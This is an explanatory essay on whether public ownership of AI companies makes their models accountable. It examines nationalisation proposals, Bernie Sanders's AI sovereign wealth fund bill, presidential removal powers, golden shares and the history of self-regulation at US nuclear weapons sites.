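# Does public ownership of AI models make them accountable, or only change who controls them?

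## The case for publicly owned AI and the objection to it

Publicly owned AI is artificial intelligence whose models, data centres or developers belong to a state, a city or another public body. Little of the most capable AI is publicly owned. Private companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train the leading models, choose what those models will refuse to do, and sell access to them. Calls for public ownership multiplied in 2026. Senator Bernie Sanders wants the American public to own half of the largest AI companies. Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*, relayed a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had floated the idea of the leading companies giving five per cent of their shares to American sovereign funds, which are state-owned investment funds. In October, Ackerman urged a full takeover in *We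 Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, arguing that oligarchs should not control a weapon of mass destruction.

People who favour public ownership usually expect more from it than a share of the profits. One newsletter writer suggested that the public sector could operate the "foundational models", the large general-purpose models on which developers build other products, "to ensure safety, ethical production and prevention of abuse". The writer also expected public operation to make training data transparent, but was unsure whether the idea was practical. The blogger Tim Boucher quoted the passage and called the idea good, but denied that public operation would guarantee these benefits. He wrote that it is "equally possible" that we get an unsafe, unethical and abusive system that is simply "run by the public", a phrase he doubted had any exact meaning.

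Boucher (2023), in *I'm not afraid of AI, I'm afraid of AI companies*, does not justify the word "equally", but his objection needs only the weaker claim that the bad outcome remains possible under a different operator. He supports a "public option", a government service that competes with private ones, because he fears companies gathering power that nobody can later take back. He concedes that a public system would at least bring matters into the open, and that people disappointed by it would have "the theoretical power to modify it", which is more than they have over a closed commercial model. That power remains theoretical unless specific people can use it, through some procedure, against managers who may not welcome it.

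### The nationalisation proposal

The security technologist Bruce Schneier and the researcher Nathan Sanders make the most ambitious recent case for publicly owned AI in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (August 2026). They doubt that either company will ever earn a lasting profit, because training a leading model costs a great deal, a newer model overtakes it within months, and rivals give away models that are only slightly weaker. If investors reach the same view, Schneier and Sanders want the US government to take over both companies and turn them into public agencies.

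The proposal would split each AI company in two. Research and product development would go to bodies like the national laboratories, which the federal government owns and Congress funds. Congress already manages a research portfolio of about $200 billion, so it has experience with this kind of work. The computing that runs the models would be managed like a water or electricity utility, with local or regional owners and strict rules for balancing user charges against the need to raise money for investment.

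Schneier and Sanders expect many benefits from public ownership. With no shareholders to satisfy, a public laboratory could refuse advertisers' money and train only on properly licensed data. It could try to be useful to society instead of pursuing artificial general intelligence, a system that would match people across most kinds of work. They expect Congress to supervise it more rigorously than venture capitalists have. The most important models would become open and transparent, and laboratories that now compete through enormous training runs could cooperate and use less energy. A market crash would make the companies cheap to acquire, but these benefits don't really depend on one, and the claims about what public agencies would do with the companies need their own support.

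Public ownership would by itself change who receives the surplus. A laboratory without private shareholders has nobody pressing it to raise the share price, which removes one reason to fill answers with advertising. It would still need revenue, at least on the utility side of the plan. *Federal Government Corporations* (2011), a survey by the Congressional Research Service, the research staff of the US Congress, describes bodies whose revenue should roughly cover their spending, and a computing utility on that model would need customers.

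Public ownership would let Congress write the agency's founding law, vote on its funding and summon its director, but legislators would decide whether to use these powers. The Congressional Research Service found that government corporations get comparatively little scrutiny from Congress unless a political or financial threat appears, partly because those funded by user fees have little effect on the federal budget. If that pattern held, a laboratory that needed an annual appropriation would have to explain itself to Congress every year, while a computing utility that covered its own costs could go largely unsupervised. The financial independence that makes the utility attractive would also weaken the supervision that the case for public ownership relies on.

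Public ownership doesn't guarantee openness either, since the owner may publish a model's training data and code or keep them secret. According to the Congressional Research Service, government corporations have won exemptions from general laws, including the Freedom of Information Act, more easily than ordinary agencies have. Public ownership also may not reduce duplicate training runs as much as hoped, because Google, Meta and the Chinese developers would keep competing after OpenAI and Anthropic left the market.

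The largest assumption is that the government owning the laboratories would act in good faith. In *How public AI can strengthen democracy*, Sanders, Schneier and Eisen (2024) proposed a federal agency, the Centers for AI Services, roughly the size of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which had 3,400 staff and a budget of $1.65 billion. They acknowledged that Congress would be creating it amid "shifting political winds", and insisted that the power to build public AI must go to institutions that "act in good faith". The 2026 essay leaves that condition out, and readers noticed the omission in comments on Schneier's website. One asked whether he had looked at what the current administration was doing, and another distrusted governments whoever led them. A third answered that China, India, Japan and Europe run public enterprises successfully. That is a fair reply, but it implies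 that the result depends on the government.

The R Street Institute, an American think tank that favours free markets, argued in June 2026 against public ownership in any form. It said that both "hard" nationalisation, meaning outright ownership, and "soft" nationalisation, through shares or profit-sharing, would let officials steer models' answers. It also cited reports by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, which found that state-owned firms suffer from politically motivated interference, unclear responsibility and "a lack of accountability". However, another of the institute's examples shows that officials can put pressure on companies the state does not own. The chairman of the Federal Communications Commission threatened private broadcasters' licences over coverage he disliked. If governments can bully private firms and neglect public ones, ownership alone does little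 to determine whether AI models are accountable.

### What "public" can mean

Advocates have not agreed on how much ownership the word "public" requires. In its *2024 Public AI White Paper*, Public Knowledge adopts the word to hold a coalition together and hopes it can be "vague but exciting". *An Alternative to Regulation* (2023) offers several designs, from a national agency like a health service to a set of library-like organisations that help people use a variety of models. Tan, Vincent and colleagues give the most developed definition in *Position: If open source is to win, it must go public* (2026). They say public AI needs public money and infrastructure, access for everyone, commitments from private companies on openness and safety, and institutions "accountable to the public" that host and maintain the models. The institutions they list include governments, national laboratories,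 public utilities, universities and nonprofits.

Other definitions are looser or stricter. Aspen Digital, a programme of the Aspen Institute, uses Joshua Tan's definition, under which a system may be publicly accessible, funded, provisioned "or governed by a public body", so meeting one of the four criteria could be enough. A white paper from the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung (2025) requires accountability, open access and a public purpose, but its core definition doesn't mention ownership. The Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator is stricter. According to Lockwood's notes on its paper, in *The National Security Case for Public AI*, it wants government to own and operate parts of the technology and to regulate private providers as utilities. A privately built model with a government grant could therefore count as public AI under Aspen Digital's definition but not under Vanderbilt's.

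Public ownership here has the narrower meaning that a public body holds legal title to a model, a company or a facility. Decision rights are the powers to set a system's aims, appoint and dismiss its managers, release it, change it and stop it. Different people often hold the title and the decision rights, and who holds the decision rights depends heavily on the legal form. The table shows the usual pattern for six forms, though individual laws and contracts depart from it. It includes publicly funded nonprofits because advocates call them public, although the state usually holds no title to them.

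| Form | Who appoints the managers | Who sets the aims | Who can stop the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministry or agency | A president or minister, sometimes with the legislature's consent | The legislature by law, the minister by instruction | The minister or the legislature |
| Public corporation | A board that the government appoints | The founding law, then the board | The board, or the legislature by changing the law |
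| Shareholding | A board that all the shareholders elect | The company's board | The company, unless the state has a majority or a veto |
| Public university | The university's governing body | Researchers, within the terms of their funding | The university, so long as it alone hosts the model |
| City | The elected council or a local utility board | The council or the board | The council or the board, within national law |
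| Nonprofit with public funding | The nonprofit's own board | The board, within the terms of its grants | The board; the funder can only withhold money |

Governments can deliberately keep the companies they own at a distance from politicians. In a public corporation, the government is the owner, but the company's own board manages it apart from the ministries. The Congressional Research Service counted 17 federal public corporations in 2011, including the Postal Service and the Tennessee Valley Authority, a power producer. It describes a part-time board of outsiders as a "buffer" between the chief executive and politicians, including the president. Whether such a buffer is desirable for AI depends on which seems worse, a president who can order a model to flatter the government or one who can't correct a model that does harm. Hybrid bodies, which mix public and private features, are even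 further from political control. The Congressional Research Service's *The Quasi Government* (2011) finds that the budget and the general management laws, the usual tools for holding agencies to account, mostly do not apply to them.

Shareholding separates ownership from control in another way. Wilkins and Tucker (2026), in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, defend public stakes as a way to give the public a democratic say over companies that are remaking work and public discussion. They also criticise the Trump administration for taking 10 per cent of the chipmaker Intel, and announcing deals with more than two dozen other companies, with little or no public debate. Other shareholders can outvote a government that holds 10 per cent of the ordinary votes, but special rights can give it far more power. The R Street Institute reports that the administration used its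 special stake in the partnership between U.S. Steel and Nippon Steel to stop the closure of an unprofitable plant in Illinois.

Ownership can change whose interests managers must serve. The US Enrichment Corporation, which processed uranium, belonged wholly to the federal government until investors bought its shares in 1998. The Department of Energy had given it the right to commercialise a laser technology on which the department had spent more than $2 billion. In June 1999 the newly private company's board cancelled the programme as commercially unviable, which dismayed department officials. The Congressional Research Service uses the case to illustrate that a private board owes its duty to shareholders and may drop a public project that is unprofitable. The case does not show that public ownership lets citizens make managers explain their decisions.

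### Accountability, and why it differs from safety

Mark Bovens, in *Two Concepts of Accountability*, distinguishes accountability as a virtue, a term of praise for officials who behave well, from accountability as a mechanism, an arrangement through which somebody can call them to account. The mechanism is easier to check. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Bovens describes it as a relation between an actor and a forum. The actor, a person or an organisation, has a duty to explain and justify its conduct. The forum, which may be a parliament, a court, an auditor or a professional body, can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences ranging from public embarrassment to a fine or a forced resignation. Consequences need not occur every time, but without the possibility of them Bovens sees only a "non-committal provision of information".

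His definition excludes several things that people call accountability. Publishing a model's training data is transparency, which may give a forum evidence but does not oblige anyone to examine it. Consulting citizens before a launch is participation, which lets them comment in advance but not pass judgement afterwards. Control is broader than accountability, because a minister can order an agency to change a model without anyone having to justify anything. A government could therefore own an AI laboratory, publish its work and direct it daily without the laboratory's conduct ever coming before a body able to question it.

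Safety is a different property again, namely how likely a system is to do serious harm, whoever answers for it. Suppose a legislative committee summons a laboratory's director, learns that the model helps people attack computer networks, and votes to keep it running because the armed forces want it. The director has answered to the committee, but the system is still dangerous. Now suppose a private company tests its model carefully and withholds a risky feature, although no outsider could have made it do either. That system may be safe, but its safety depends on the company's goodwill, which the next chief executive may not share.

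Accountability and safety affect each other. Bovens points out that officials who expect questions often adjust their conduct beforehand, and that feedback from a forum can help an organisation learn. But a forum mostly judges after the event, when some harm can no longer be undone. Openness can also reduce safety. Tan and colleagues, who support open models, concede that these are often less safe than closed ones because volunteers and poorly funded organisations cannot keep up the necessary testing and monitoring. Once developers publish a model's weights, the trained parameters that let anyone run or alter it, no forum can recall the copies.

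### From the voter to the engineer

In a democracy, accountability is mainly to the voters, through a chain of delegation, the series of appointments that links them to the people who run a system. *Delegation and Accountability in Parliamentary Democracies* (Strøm, 2000) analyses such chains with agency theory, the study of what goes wrong when one person acts on another's behalf. The person delegating may choose badly (adverse selection), or the person chosen may behave differently once nobody is watching (moral hazard). A later comparative book with the same title follows delegation in 17 West European countries from voters to representatives, from parliament to the prime minister and cabinet, within the cabinet, and from ministers to civil servants. A publicly owned AI laboratory would add several steps to the end of this chain.

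The American public laboratory that Schneier and Sanders propose might have to decide whether to release a model that has failed a safety test. Voters elect a president and a Congress, but each vote also covers taxes, wars and everything else, so it conveys almost nothing about what voters want done with AI. Congress would then pass a law founding the laboratory. If that law required the laboratory to maximise usefulness to society, as Schneier and Sanders suggest, it would not settle whether to release the model or delay it. The president would appoint a cabinet secretary, perhaps for loyalty or for skill in some other field, who would have many agencies to oversee. The secretary or a board would choose the laboratory's director. A board may shield the director from proper orders as well as improper ones.

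The director and the officials above may not know about a model's failures, because they depend on what the engineers report. Engineers pick the tests, set the pass marks and decide which failures to mention. The director may receive a page of results, the secretary a paragraph, and Congress an assurance that the model met the laboratory's standards. A failed test can drop out of these reports without anyone lying. If a contractor operates the laboratory, the results also pass through its managers, who have an interest in keeping the contract.

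When something goes wrong, the forum also has to find out who was responsible. This is difficult because committees amend decisions and staff leave, until an organisation's conduct rests on "fatherless traditions and orphaned decisions", which Bovens calls the problem of many hands. Blaming the director may be unfair, but tracing each engineer's part is much harder. Democracies therefore do not rely only on the chain of accountability that runs from engineers up to voters. Courts, auditors and ombudsmen can examine an agency directly, without waiting for a complaint to reach voters and return as an order. A private laboratory has a shorter chain, from shareholders through a board to the staff, but voters are not part of it and can hold the engineers to account only through law.

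### Six questions for any public system

A citizen who knows only that an AI system is "run by the public" therefore lacks most of the information they would need. The answers to six questions about the system supply the rest.

1. Who appoints and dismisses the people in charge? Managers pay attention to whoever can end their jobs, and that may be a minister, a board or a contractor.
2. Who sets the aims? A public owner can pursue cheap services, military advantage or its own re-election, and engineers will train and test the model for whichever aim they receive.
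3. Who can inspect? A forum cannot question what it never sees, and an inspector who works for the operator has reasons to look away.
4. Who can stop the system? Boucher's theoretical power becomes a practical one only when a particular body can order a change or a shutdown and make the order stick.
5. Who can obtain redress? Redress is a way for a person whom a system has harmed to challenge the decision and receive compensation, and an election cannot provide it, least of all to a small or unpopular group.
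6. Who pays when it fails? Under sovereign immunity nobody can sue or fine a state unless it has consented by law. Most European countries also exempt public bodies from criminal liability, according to Bovens, while most American government corporations can face civil suits, according to the Congressional Research Service. Even a successful claim may cost the responsible officials nothing, because the money comes from taxpayers or from the people who use the service.

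## A bill to give the American public half of the largest AI companies

Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* on 18 June 2026. It would move half the shares of every large American AI company into a public fund, and seven commissioners would decide how the fund voted. His office promised in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that the commissioners would "block decisions that hurt the American people" and push for policies that help them. The bill is a 38-page legal text, so anyone can check who would hold each power. Most other plans for publicly owned AI are essays, such as Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders's proposal to nationalise OpenAI and Anthropic.

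The bill has little chance of passing soon. Roll Call, in *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026), judged it unlikely to become law while Republicans control Congress. The legislation tracker BillTrack50, in *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026), lists a single sponsor and no action since the Senate referred the bill to its Finance Committee on the day Sanders introduced it. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

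### How the fund would get its shares

The tax would apply to any company or partnership that takes in more than $200 million a year from AI. The bill counts four kinds of business as AI: running data centres, making the chips and computers that go into them, building advanced robots, and developing or selling large models. A model is large if its training took at least 10^25 arithmetic operations. The centre-right think tank American Action Forum, in *An End to AI Competition?*, expects the tax to reach well beyond the leading firms, and a maker of warehouse robots could plausibly qualify. A company with other businesses would have 90 days to separate them from its AI business, so Alphabet would presumably have to split its AI work from Google's search advertising.

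Companies would have to pay the tax in newly issued shares, not existing ones. A company with 100 shares would issue another 100 to the fund, which would then own half of the 200. A founder with 20 shares would keep all 20, but their stake would fall from a fifth of the company to a tenth. If the company later gave 10 new shares to its staff, it would owe the fund another 10, which would keep the public's portion at half.

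Two details make the fund more powerful than a 50 per cent stake might seem. The fund would receive half of every class of shares, including the special class with extra votes that many technology founders use to keep control. The bill also calculates the penalty for underpaying as if the public's portion were 60 per cent. The company with 100 shares would then have to issue at least 150 new ones, giving the fund a majority.

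Shareholders would certainly sue. *Government Ownership Isn't the Answer to AI Anxiety* (Huddleston and DeHaven, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, cites the law professor Ilya Somin's argument that the transfer would violate the Fifth Amendment, which forbids the government to take private property without just compensation. Somin thinks the transfer would be a confiscation even if it were called a tax. Sanders's side would have to persuade judges that Congress's power to tax extends to taking half of a company.

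### The thousand-dollar dividend

Sanders's office values the fund at $7 trillion and says an annual dividend of 5 per cent could pay every American more than $1,000. Five per cent of $7 trillion is $350 billion, or about $1,030 each for roughly 340 million people.

It is less certain that people would receive that much. The bill only authorises Congress to appropriate the money, so Congress would still have to vote to do so. It also lets Congress spend the same money on health care, education, housing and the environment, which would leave less for payments to individuals.

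The fund would also need cash, but its holdings would be shares. Private shareholders would receive half of any dividends, so the companies would have to pay out $700 billion a year for the fund to collect $350 billion. Fortune (2026) described the AI start-ups preparing to sell shares to the public as "massively unprofitable". Under the bill, no payout can require the fund to sell its holdings. The commissioners could perhaps sell some anyway, but the public would lose a vote with each share sold.

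According to Sanders's office, the companies, not the federal government, would bear the losses if AI valuations fell. That is true in the sense that the government would have paid nothing for its shares. But people who relied on the dividend would lose income, since a halving of share prices would cut the cheque to about $500. Such payments can vary widely from year to year. Alaska's oil fund paid each resident $3,284 in 2022 and $1,312 in 2023, according to the bill's findings. The bill forbids using the fund to rescue a failing AI company, although Congress could approve other money for a rescue.

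### What half the votes could stop

The text sets no voting rule for the seven commissioners. If a simple majority is enough, four people could decide how to cast half the votes at every large AI company in the country.

With half the votes, the fund could always defeat an ordinary resolution, which needs more than half to pass. In the company with 200 shares, if the fund cast its 100 votes against a proposal, at most 100 could be cast in favour. The fund couldn't pass a proposal if every other shareholder voted against it, either. In practice, though, some shareholders don't vote. If the owners of 20 private shares didn't vote, the fund would have 100 of the 180 votes cast and could pass a proposal alone. Mergers and changes to a company's constitution are harder to pass, because American company law usually requires a majority of all the shares, including those whose owners don't vote.

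However, shareholders vote on few of the decisions that make a model safe or dangerous. They elect directors, approve mergers and usually have to approve any increase in the number of shares a company may issue. Managers, supervised by the board, decide what to train, what the model should refuse and when to release it. If they planned to release a model that had failed a safety test, the fund would not get a vote on the release.

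The public directors on the board would have to act instead. The bill directs the commission to win as many board seats as its shares allow, but sets no number. If it won five of ten seats, the public directors could defeat any board motion, but they would need at least one private director's vote to order a delay. Without that vote, the managers could go ahead.

Sanders says that the American people "must have the ability to slow it down". A veto is poorly suited to that because it only blocks new decisions, and the leading companies already train larger models every year. The commission's best way to influence them might be through fundraising. A company that wanted to raise billions by selling shares might need its shareholders' permission, and the commission could refuse until the managers agreed to more testing.

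The bill also makes it hard for the commission to slow several companies at once. It forbids the commission from using its votes in competing companies in any way that coordinates, or has the effect of coordinating, how they compete. American Action Forum doubts that anyone could enforce this while all the fund's directors pursued the same goals, and points out that federal law already bars a person from sitting on the boards of two competitors. But strict enforcement would hamper the commission's work on safety. If it delayed a dangerous model at only one company, rivals could overtake that company, but if it voted for the same delay at all of them, they could complain that it had coordinated their release dates.

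### Directors who may put the public first

Unlike ordinary directors, who serve the company and its shareholders, the fund's directors would have to pursue five goals: worker welfare, public safety, fair competition among AI companies, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. They could do so even against the financial interests of the company and its other shareholders. Nobody could sue them or challenge a board's decision for advancing those goals. American Action Forum reads the clause as also protecting private directors who vote with the fund's directors.

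These clauses would give a public body a way to hold company boards accountable. A director could vote to withhold a profitable but dangerous model without fearing a shareholder lawsuit, but would have to justify that vote to the commission. The clauses would also take away shareholders' current ability to make directors defend their decisions in court.

The immunity is limited, so a director who took a bribe would still be liable. The bill's failure to rank the five goals is a larger problem. A director could defend an early release as good for a company's solvency, or a delay as good for public safety. The bill gives no one outside the commission a right to sue a director who neglects the goals. The directors would therefore answer mainly to the people who chose them, who might be reluctant to admit a bad choice.

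The bill does not require anyone to inspect or test models, publish safety findings or compensate people whom a model harms. The public directors could probably see a company's internal test results, because directors ordinarily have access to company records, but they would have to keep much of what they learned confidential. People whom a model harmed could still sue the company under ordinary law. If they won, the public would bear half the cost through the value of its shares.

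The bill requires the commission to publish, at least once a quarter, a complete record of how it voted. Each year the commission must also report on the positions taken by "each commissioner serving on the board" of an AI company. There could be no such commissioner, because another clause bars anyone who sits on an AI company's board from the commission. The drafters presumably meant the fund's representatives. Even if this were corrected, the report would still leave out important information that the company had not made public, which could easily include a failed safety test.

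### Whether a president could control the commission

The president would nominate the commissioners, but only from lists supplied by congressional leaders, and the Senate would confirm them. The Senate majority leader would supply the names for four seats: the chair, a representative of labour, an AI expert, and a member for public safety or national security. The Speaker of the House would supply the names for the vice-chair, an experienced manager of public funds, and a privacy expert.

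Sanders's office describes the names as bipartisan, but the bill's text only partly supports that. No more than four commissioners may belong to one party. But the majority party's leaders in each chamber write the lists, and the minority's only formal role is to be consulted, through its senior member on a relevant committee, about five of the seven seats. The bill also sets no deadline for the lists, so a majority leader who disliked the fund could submit none and leave four seats empty.

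Commissioners would serve for five years, and the president could remove them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". Congress had given members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law, the same protection. Eleven days after Sanders introduced the bill, the US Supreme Court struck down the FTC's protection by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026).

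President Trump had dismissed Rebecca Slaughter, an FTC commissioner, without claiming any of the permitted grounds. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the Supreme Court majority reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to the president alone, so the president must be free to dismiss any officer who uses it. The majority found that the FTC uses this power when it makes binding rules, decides cases and sues companies, so it overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that had allowed Congress to protect commissioners from being dismissed at will. The Research Service considers similar protections at dozens of other agencies to be on "precarious legal footing".

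One argument for treating Sanders's commission differently is that it would vote shares, as any investor does, and would not make rules, decide cases or fine anyone. The Court did not define executive power completely, and Chief Justice John Roberts accepted that some offices may carry none, according to Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026). But the Court also held that an agency exercises executive power when it "executes" a congressional mandate against private parties. Sanders's commission comes close to that description, because it would sit inside the Treasury and pursue goals set by Congress, using shares that the government had taken through a tax.

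The other way the removal clause could survive is through the exception for the Federal Reserve, the American central bank. On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, the Court upheld the Reserve governors' protection from removal because of the bank's "distinct historical tradition". Bomboy (2026), in *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*, calls that ruling narrow because the administration had failed to let the governor, Lisa Cook, argue her case. A commission founded in 2026 would have no such tradition. The removal clause would probably fail, though no court has ruled on a body that only holds and votes shares.

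If judges struck out only that clause, the rest of the law would stand, including the public's half of the votes. A president could then dismiss commissioners for votes the president disliked, as Trump has already dismissed directors of the Tennessee Valley Authority. Replacements would still have to come from the lists and win the Senate's consent, but those requirements wouldn't limit removals. Since the bill sets no quorum, a court would have to decide whether three remaining commissioners loyal to the president could keep casting the fund's votes.

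The Congressional Research Service suggests ways for Congress to limit presidential influence without protecting members from being fired. Congress could require a quorum, or more than a bare majority for any decision. If Sanders's commission needed five votes out of seven, at least one would have to come from outside the largest party. But the fund's shares would then go unvoted when too few members agreed, and the commission would find it harder to use its veto.

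Roberts wrote that officials can "remain accountable to the President, and the President to the people" only if the president can dismiss them, according to Democracy Docket's *Shattering decades of precedent, Supreme Court expands Trump's dismissal powers*. Dismissal at will does shorten the chain of delegation between voters and commissioners, but a second-term president will not face the voters again. Sanders wants to take decisions about AI away from fewer than a dozen "oligarchs". After *Slaughter*, his bill might instead give one person the largest say in all of the companies.

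### Smaller stakes, and one share with a veto

Other proposals would give the government fewer votes, and so less power to misuse. The Commerce Department acquired the government's 10 per cent stake in Intel in 2025, when it ended a grant from the Biden years. Wilkins and Tucker report that by July 2026 the stake was worth five times what the government had paid. But it carries very little control. When Intel announced the deal, it said that the government would have no board seat or special right to information, and would vote with Intel's board on most matters.

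OpenAI's plans also centre on money. In April 2026 the company proposed a public wealth fund that would invest in AI companies and distribute the proceeds to citizens, according to The Financial Express's *Three ways Trump could get a stake in AI firms*. Altman later suggested a 5 per cent stake in every leading company, which would pay each American about $100 a year at Sanders's valuation and rate of payment. The Next Web (2026) pointed out that nobody had settled what votes the shares would carry, or how they would fit with the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that legally controls the company.

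President Trump's version is even vaguer. Ma (2026) reported in *Former AI czar calls Sanders' proposal for government equity a 'stupidity tax'* that he spoke of a "partnership" in which companies might give "pieces" of themselves to the public, and predicted that Americans would like AI better as a result. He did not say who would vote the shares. The companies might hand them over voluntarily, but refusing a president who can withhold federal support would be risky. They depend on the government for regulatory and logistical support, as NOTUS noted in *Trump's Plan to Meet With AI Companies Was News to AI Companies*.

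The government's "golden share" in US Steel has the opposite design, with a veto but almost no ownership. The Trump administration demanded it as a condition of the company's merger with Nippon Steel of Japan. The share carries no meaningful claim on profits, but the president or a delegate can block certain decisions, such as moving the headquarters from Pittsburgh, sending production abroad or closing plants early. The administration used the share to keep the Illinois plant open.

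A golden share in an AI company could require the government's consent before the company released a model that had failed a safety test. Owning half the ordinary shares would not give the public that power. But the US Steel golden share leaves the choice to the president, and an AI share like it would let a president approve a dangerous model, or block a harmless one, without explaining the decision.

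### Owning and regulating the same companies

Critics of public stakes worry most about a regulator that profits from the companies it regulates. Huddleston and DeHaven expect officials to hesitate to enforce rules that would lower the value of the government's shares, and to favour those companies when buying software. Some non-libertarians share the concern. Nat Purser of Public Knowledge, which campaigns for public AI, sees "substantial conflicts of interest" in the government being both shareholder and regulator, as quoted in WinBuzzer's *OpenAI Pitches Government Stake Ahead of IPO* (2026). On safety, Axios's *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) says that a government with 5 per cent of OpenAI would have a financial interest in whether to limit the release of an OpenAI model. Tom's Hardware highlighted the timing of the offer in *OpenAI floats 5 percent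 government stake days after Washington delayed GPT-5.6*.

Under Sanders's bill, the conflict would extend to voters. A safety rule that reduced the companies' value by a tenth would cut each person's dividend by about $100 a year, and industry lobbyists would make sure people knew. Putting the shares under a separate commission would not remove this conflict, because Congress would both write the safety rules and spend the fund's money.

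Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, proposes that the government keep the financial stake but give up most of the control. A separate fund would hold the shares, with few or no votes, and the ministries that regulate or buy AI would have no part in running it. The companies would still be subject to competition law, liability and safety rules. This would make it much harder for a minister to use a company's board to influence its models. The government would still have a reason to care about profits, because strict rules lower the value of non-voting shares too.

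Critics also worry that the government would direct the companies for political ends. American Action Forum predicts that suppliers would win contracts through their relationship with the White House rather than the quality of their products. David Sacks, formerly Trump's chief adviser on AI, warned that nationalisation would speed up a "corporate-government fusion" and that officials could use AI to rewrite history and enforce conformity. Huddleston and DeHaven add that a government shareholder might gain access to what users tell their chatbots. Sanders's bill contains no clause against any of this, and a director could cite a goal as broad as "public safety" when asking a company to change a model's answers or share its users' data.

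Still, officials can apply this kind of pressure without shares, as the threats to private broadcasters' licences showed. Huddleston and DeHaven give an example from AI, in which the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to change its product. Shares would give officials another means of pressure, which they could use privately in the boardroom.

Wilkins and Tucker reply that public shareholding is ordinary. They write that nearly every country in Europe and Asia practises some form of it, and that public owners at Volkswagen, Renault and British Steel have limited how many jobs moved abroad. They want public stakes to give people a democratic say, and they regard the argument over state versus market as a distraction from that goal. Their examples show that a democracy can own part of a large company without taking over the whole economy, and that public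 owners can protect jobs.

The examples give less reason to think that public ownership prevents dangerous products. The German state of Lower Saxony held a fifth of Volkswagen's votes and two seats on its supervisory board while the company was fitting diesel cars with software that cheated emissions tests. American regulators, whose governments had no stake in the company, exposed the fraud in 2015.

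## The American nuclear weapons laboratories and plants, which the government owned and inspected itself

The federal government has owned the main laboratories that design American nuclear weapons and the plants that build them since the Second World War. For four decades it also wrote the sites' safety rules and checked its own compliance, mostly in secret. Any failures there can't be blamed on too little public ownership, as Volkswagen's emissions fraud could be, since Lower Saxony held only a fifth of that company's votes. Schneier and Sanders want AI research to go to bodies like the national laboratories, and the weapons laboratories are among the oldest of these.

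### A public owner with private operators

The US Army built the first sites for the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme to make an atomic bomb, and hired universities and companies to run them. The University of California managed Los Alamos in New Mexico, where physicists designed the bomb. The chemical company DuPont ran Hanford in Washington state, where reactors made plutonium. This arrangement, called contractor operation, continued after the war. The government owns the site, chooses the contractor and pays the contractor's costs plus a fee, while the contractor employs the scientists and runs the site from day to day.

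In 1947 the Atomic Energy Commission, a civilian agency, took over the sites from the Army. The president appointed its five commissioners with the Senate's consent and approved the production of weapons each year. A joint committee of Congress supervised the commission, usually behind closed doors. Elected politicians therefore chose the commissioners and set the commission's aims. But the commission inspected its own sites, and people living nearby had little means of finding out what the sites released, let alone suing over it.

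Officials usually put production ahead of workers and the environment. AllGov's *Office of Environment, Health, Safety and Security*, a history of the government's safety office for the sites, attributes this to their overriding goal of building more weapons than the Soviet Union.

The commission acquired a second conflict of interest in 1954, when Congress allowed private companies to build nuclear power stations and told the commission to both promote and regulate the industry. Congress ended this with a 1974 law that split up the commission. The new Nuclear Regulatory Commission licensed and inspected civilian reactors, while a separate agency took over research and weapons and became part of the Department of Energy in 1977.

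The weapons plants stayed outside the new regulator's authority. Congress had thus ended self-regulation for power stations, which mostly belonged to private companies, but kept it for the government's bomb factories. Under self-regulation, the body that runs a hazardous activity also sets or enforces its safety rules. The law still gives the energy secretary both jobs. *Overview of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (Sosson, 2026), a set of Energy Department slides, quotes the law as describing the secretary as "operator and regulator of the defense nuclear facilities".

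### The iodine release at Hanford

In early December 1949, operators at Hanford deliberately released radioactive iodine over eastern Washington. The Soviet Union had tested its first bomb that August, and American officials wanted to practise detecting a plutonium plant from the air. The operators normally let used reactor fuel cool for about three months before dissolving it to extract the plutonium. For this test they let it cool for only 16 days. Iodine-131 loses half its radioactivity every eight days, so a quarter of it remained, compared with less than a thousandth after three months.

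The release was roughly 8,000 curies, a unit of radioactivity, and officials did not warn the people downwind. The accident at the Three Mile Island power station in 1979 released fewer than 30 curies of the same iodine. Iodine concentrates in the thyroid gland, and children are particularly exposed because they drink milk from cows that have grazed on contaminated grass.

Those people learned of the release in 1986, after campaigners and journalists pressed the Energy Department into publishing about 19,000 pages of Hanford's records. The records also showed that ordinary plutonium production in the plant's first years had released far more iodine into the air than the test. The health effects are uncertain. A federal study completed in 2002 found no link between people's estimated doses and thyroid disease.

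Even if the release harmed nobody, for more than 36 years no public body outside the secret programme could question the people who had approved it. By then most of them had retired or died. Elections could not have helped, because voters did not know about the release.

### Inspectors who could advise but not order

In 1988 Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, the first permanent outside check on the laboratories and plants. The accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl had made legislators doubt that the Energy Department could supervise itself. GAO's *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2025), a review by the audit office of Congress, suggests that legislators may have recognised the danger that internal inspectors would trade off safety against production.

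The president appoints the board's five members, who must be respected experts in nuclear safety, and the Senate confirms them. No more than three may belong to one party. With a staff of around 110, they oversee about 100 facilities at ten sites. Inspectors work permanently at five of the sites, and the board publishes their weekly reports.

The board therefore changed who can inspect the system but not who can stop it, because it cannot close a plant or fine anyone. Its strongest tool is a formal recommendation, which it must publish and which the energy secretary must answer in writing but may reject. In Bovens's terms, the board is a forum that can demand an explanation and pass judgement, but the main consequence it can impose is embarrassment.

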